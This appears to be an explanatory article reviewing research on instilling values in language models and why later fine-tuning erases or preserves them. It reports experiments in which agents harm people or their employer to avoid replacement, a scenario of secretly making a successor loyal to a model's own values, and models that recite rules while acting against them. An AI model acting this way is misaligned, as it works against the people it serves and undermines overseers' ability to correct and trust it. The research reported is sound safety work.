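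Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The same answers left different dispositions, as the prediction about attributed reasons requires. Some of the difference came from the documents, which described the two values directly. But copies that read the documents without the cheese training showed the values less, so combining the reason with the behaviour had a stronger effect than the reason alone.

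Li and colleagues then tested the method in scenarios where an AI agent could harm people or its employer to avoid being replaced. The documents explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on ordinary conversations that did not resemble the scenarios.

| Training | Harmful behaviour, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful behaviour, Qwen3-32B |
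|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Explanatory documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

When Qwen3-32B was trained on far more conversations with written-out reasoning, it did about as well without the documents as with them.

Li and colleagues compared documents based on five short rules with two longer versions, one that explained each rule and one that divided it into detailed sub-rules. Both longer versions reduced harmful behaviour more than the short rules alone. The explanations did more than the sub-rules to stop models from twisting their own safety rules to justify harm. The rate of this failure in Qwen2.5-32B was 20% with the short rules, 12% with the sub-rules and 2% with the explanations.

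Anthropic's experiments on its own models had similar results. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on examples of good conduct helped far more when the examples included ethical reasoning. They then tried conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude only gives advice. About 3 million tokens of this advice reduced harmful behaviour as much as 85 million tokens of examples in which the AI itself faced temptation. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of Claude's values. The rate of harmful behaviour fell from 22% to about 1% with this step, but only to 19% without it. Rewriting probably improved the answers in several ways, so the reasons may not explain the whole difference.

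Kutasov and colleagues also report what looks like inoculation in reverse. Training a model on answers in which it behaved well reduced harmful behaviour more when an instruction to stop at nothing came before those answers. Good behaviour is less likely after such an instruction, so training has more to change, just as it has less to change when a prompt has already asked for the bad behaviour that follows.

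## Why does later training undo some changes and not others?

Developers usually keep training a model after it behaves well. If a chatbot has learned to be candid, later training on tax law can make it less candid, even if none of the tax examples discourage candour. This can happen because a neural network stores everything it learns in the same weights. Training on tax law may change weights that the candour depends on, and nothing in the tax examples will correct the change.

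When later training erases what a model learned earlier, computer scientists call it catastrophic forgetting, which McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, note that large language models don't usually lose everything they learned in pretraining, but that further training often makes them worse at other tasks. They also cite evidence that a little retraining can revive a behaviour that seemed to be gone.

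Small changes made late in training seem especially easy to lose. Pretraining may use hundreds of billions of tokens from many kinds of text, while training for candour might use only a few million tokens of similar text.

### The elasticity theory

Ji, Wang and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that this difference in size explains why fine-tuning is fragile. They use "elasticity" to mean a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour under further training.

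Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. An efficient code gives short labels to likely tokens and long labels to unlikely ones:

bits needed for a token = −log₂(probability the model gave it)

A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. When it has to fit new data as well, losing some accuracy on a small dataset costs less in total than losing the same accuracy on a huge one. Ji and colleagues derive a rule for how much a little new training worsens the fit to each earlier dataset:

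loss of fit ∝ 1 / size of the dataset

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

Suppose pretraining used 500 billion tokens and training for candour used 500 million, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. If some later training raises the model's loss on the pretraining text by 0.001 bits per token, the rule implies an increase of about 1 bit per token on the candid replies. Each token of the candid replies becomes half as likely, while tokens of pretraining text become only about 0.07% less likely, too small a change to notice.

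The theory assumes that the datasets are distinct and independent, that the new data is small compared with the fine-tuning data, and that the frequencies of different responses follow a particular power law. Ji and colleagues name the power law assumption as their main theoretical limitation. The derivation also assumes that the model learns from all the datasets together. Real training uses them in order, so the latest examples may have more influence than their number alone would give them.

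Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that moving a model away from its pretrained state is harder than moving it back. They saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers gave a lower training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text) in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. This is fairly weak evidence for resistance, because loss also depends on how predictable the answers are.

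The second prediction, rebound, is that a model trained further in one direction falls back faster. The researchers trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, and did the same with safe and unsafe answers. Models that had seen more positive examples started with higher scores, but their scores dropped more quickly before the decline slowed. Rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that deeper training moves a model further from its stable pretrained state and so creates a stronger restoring force.

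The early drop and later levelling off resemble the relapse curve for smokers. But training on negative reviews teaches the opposite of training on positive ones, so the experiment is closer to paying a former smoker to smoke again than to an ordinary relapse.

### A pull in both directions

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different account of rebound, which doesn't depend on the size of the pretraining data. Fine-tuning lowers the score of any token that the model predicts more often than it appears in the training data, so it pushes down whatever the model now tends to produce, unless the new data contain it too. In a simplified case that ignores similarities between tokens, the resulting pull on a trait such as safety is:

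pull = −(share of safe answers × their concentration) + (share of unsafe answers × their concentration)

Concentration is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens. It is 1 if safe answers always begin with the same word and 0.1 if they begin equally often with ten different words.

Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time, and its unsafe answers have a concentration of 0.1. If all its safe answers open with the same word, the pull away from safety is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If they open in ten equally common ways, the pull is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08, about a tenth as strong. Varied training data should therefore produce a more durable trait.

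Huang and colleagues trained models with 2 and 8 billion weights on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to a deliberate mixture of styles. They then trained the models further on either unsafe answers or Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and replies. Models trained on narrower sets of safe answers lost their safety faster from the same starting level of safety. This happened even with Alpaca, so the result is one of the more useful ones for judging the effects of unrelated training.

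Models that had learned to behave harmfully also returned to normal after a few steps of training on harmless answers. Harmful behavior can be as unstable as good behavior, at least when it comes from a short course of fine-tuning.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained a trait into a model, trained it out until the model scored about the same as before, and then trained it in again. The longer the first training had lasted, the faster the model relearned the trait. The first training had left a trace that didn't show in the model's behaviour, as in the owl chains, where the internal trace outlasted the answers. Elasticity alone doesn't predict this, because it describes a return to the pretrained state, and these models had not quite returned to it. The result supports the prediction that old dispositions remain and are easier to revive than to create. However, Huang and colleagues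 didn't directly measure the two forces in their theory, and they studied only supervised fine-tuning on limited data.

### Changes made before the assistant exists

If pretraining has such a lasting effect, a developer might do better to put the desired character into the pretraining data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens were for midtraining, a stage that uses higher-quality text. The researchers added invented articles, textbook passages and stories about AI systems that behaved well under temptation to the data for some models. Other models received stories about AI systems that behaved badly. The additions made up about 1% of the text.

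The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own values. The researchers wrote no matching documents for 1,503 of these scenarios. On those, the documents about good behaviour reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, so the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions. Removing nearly all discussion of AI from the data reduced the rate less, to 22%.

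Every model then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference training. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option when told that it was an AI, on the questions that did have matching documents. The last column shows how much of each model's difference from the model without added documents remained after post-training. For the first set of good examples, that is (41.0 − 12.4) / (44.7 − 9.2), or 81%.

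| Documents added | Before post-training | After post-training | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% | |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 81% |
| Good behaviour, midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% | 54% |
| Good behaviour, short extra stage at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% | 61% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | Reversed |
| Bad behaviour, midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 26% |
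| Bad behaviour, short extra stage at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% | 23% |

Documents added late in training changed the models most at first, but when the documents showed good behaviour, the effect lasted best if they were added throughout training. However, the models given documents throughout read about 5.5 billion tokens of them, while the others read only 500 million, so the effect may have lasted better because of the amount rather than the timing. The two late stages used equal amounts, and the effect of the later one lasted slightly better for good behaviour and slightly worse for bad.

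The effects of the bad documents mostly disappeared after post-training, and in one case the model ended up better behaved than the model trained without added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Post-training included about 150,000 safety examples, which presumably counteracted the bad documents but not the good ones.

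Tice and colleagues trained each version once and measured choices between two options, which is very different from observing an AI agent at work. They also found that good documents didn't protect models from becoming broadly malicious after narrow training on unsafe data.

### When unrelated training wears a trait away

A much smaller experiment, in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), had a less encouraging result. They studied compassion for animals because they wanted a trait that ordinary training neither rewards nor punishes. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on about 2,500 documents in which concern for animals led to good results, and another on about as many questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. A second model scored both copies' answers to 26 questions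 about situations such as farming and wildlife management.

| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but later training on 5,000 ordinary examples removed it. The comparison doesn't show that documents are better in themselves, because the copy trained on documents had 5.12 million relevant tokens and the other had 0.19 million. The rise in the last row is odd, since the later training didn't concern animals. Practice in answering questions may have raised the scores, in which case the test doesn't measure only compassion.

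Models trained on the animal documents also became more compassionate towards humans, whom the documents never mentioned, and this part of the change lasted through ordinary instruction training.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from Tice and colleagues' because they added the documents to a model that was already an assistant. The amount of text is at least as good an explanation, because even the late additions in *Alignment Pretraining* were about 100 times as large as Brazilek and Tidmarsh's.

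More training doesn't guarantee that a change will survive, though. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about a fictional shipping service. The documents described dispatchers who chose crews by a charter of fair rules, even when another crew was cheaper. The researchers then trained the model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

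The researchers repeated the practice stage but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. A model trained on documents about profit changed in the other direction, and its profitable choices fell from 92% to 46%. A pull towards pretraining can't easily explain changes in opposite directions, especially in a fictional world that pretraining never covered.

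The persona selection arithmetic explains this better. An example that both motives predict equally well leaves their relative weights unchanged, however often it appears. If a profit-seeker would make a choice 90% of the time and a charter-follower 10%, each example of that choice multiplies the odds of profit-seeking by nine. Only the 164 conflicting examples carried any information about the motive. Across three models and a wide range of document quantities, the content of this last stage mattered more than the amount of text the model was trained on beforehand.

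In conversation, both charter models could still recite the rules and claimed to prefer them to profit, although one had largely stopped acting on them.

Researchers know less about whether a change's location in the network affects how long it lasts. A model processes text through a series of layers, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite evidence that fine-tuning mostly alters the later ones. Mukherjee and colleagues restricted fine-tuning to a few layers at a time and found that unsafe advice spread more readily to new subjects when they changed earlier layers. They didn't train the models any further, so their results don't show whether changes to earlier layers also last longer.

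### Do a model's own outputs overwrite less?

A developer can also protect old traits by choosing gentler training afterwards, such as reinforcement learning, which strengthens the model's own better answers. Chen and colleagues compared this with supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers. These are their results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, in percentage points of accuracy:

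| New task | Outside answers: gain on the task | Outside answers: change elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain on the task | Reinforcement learning: change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |

The other tasks included two tests of safety, so the losses weren't confined to knowledge and skills.

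Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model from where it started. They measure the distance on the new task with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

distance = Σ p₀(y) × ln(p₀(y) / p(y))

Here p₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training and p(y) is its probability afterwards. Suppose a chatbot can respond to a weak business plan in three ways, and a developer wants to remove the flattery:

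| | Gentle criticism | Blunt criticism | Flattery | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0 |
| After rewarding its own frank answers | 82.5% | 16.5% | 1% | 1.2 |
| After copying a blunt outsider | 1% | 98% | 1% | 3.2 |

Both trained versions are frank 99% of the time. The first keeps the original model's balance between gentle and blunt criticism. The second also changes that balance, so it moves almost three times as far from the original model. Reinforcement learning tends to produce the smaller change because it can only strengthen answers the model already gives.

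This distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment with a small image classifier, and 71% in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would move the classifier least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the data seem to matter more than the method. Chen and colleagues agree that training on its own outputs protects a model from forgetting, but in their experiments the link between distance and forgetting didn't always hold.

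Training a model on its own answers can still cause forgetting if it wrote them before training began. Chen and colleagues had a model write answers in advance and kept the correct ones. Supervised training on these caused severe forgetting, but when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Training on the model's current outputs preserved more of its other abilities than training on a fixed set of successful answers, even though those answers came from the same model with extra information. This matters for methods such as Open Character Training, which trains the model on a finished set of its own transcripts.

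### The cost of a gentle change

Training that stays close to the starting model should preserve its faults as well as its abilities. In the invented example, rewarding frank answers about business plans nearly eliminates flattery there, but a model that has changed so little may still flatter people about their poems. Training it to copy the blunt outsider might change its general character more, but would also do more damage to its other abilities. A developer may therefore need to change the model a lot to replace an old disposition, and should then keep later changes small if the new one is to last. None of these studies installed the same trait by both methods and then compared how well it survived identical later training.

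Reinforcement learning can also weaken a disposition while preserving test scores. According to *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), training on tasks with checkable answers makes a model's accuracy depend less on the character its prompt assigns, but can also make the model worse at staying in character. Baines and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the supervised practice stage with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous choices. In the model they used for this test, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points under supervised training, but by only 8 points under reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The charter model that reasoned in writing often used the charter's ideas to narrow the options, sometimes quoting its exact phrases, and then picked the profitable crew.
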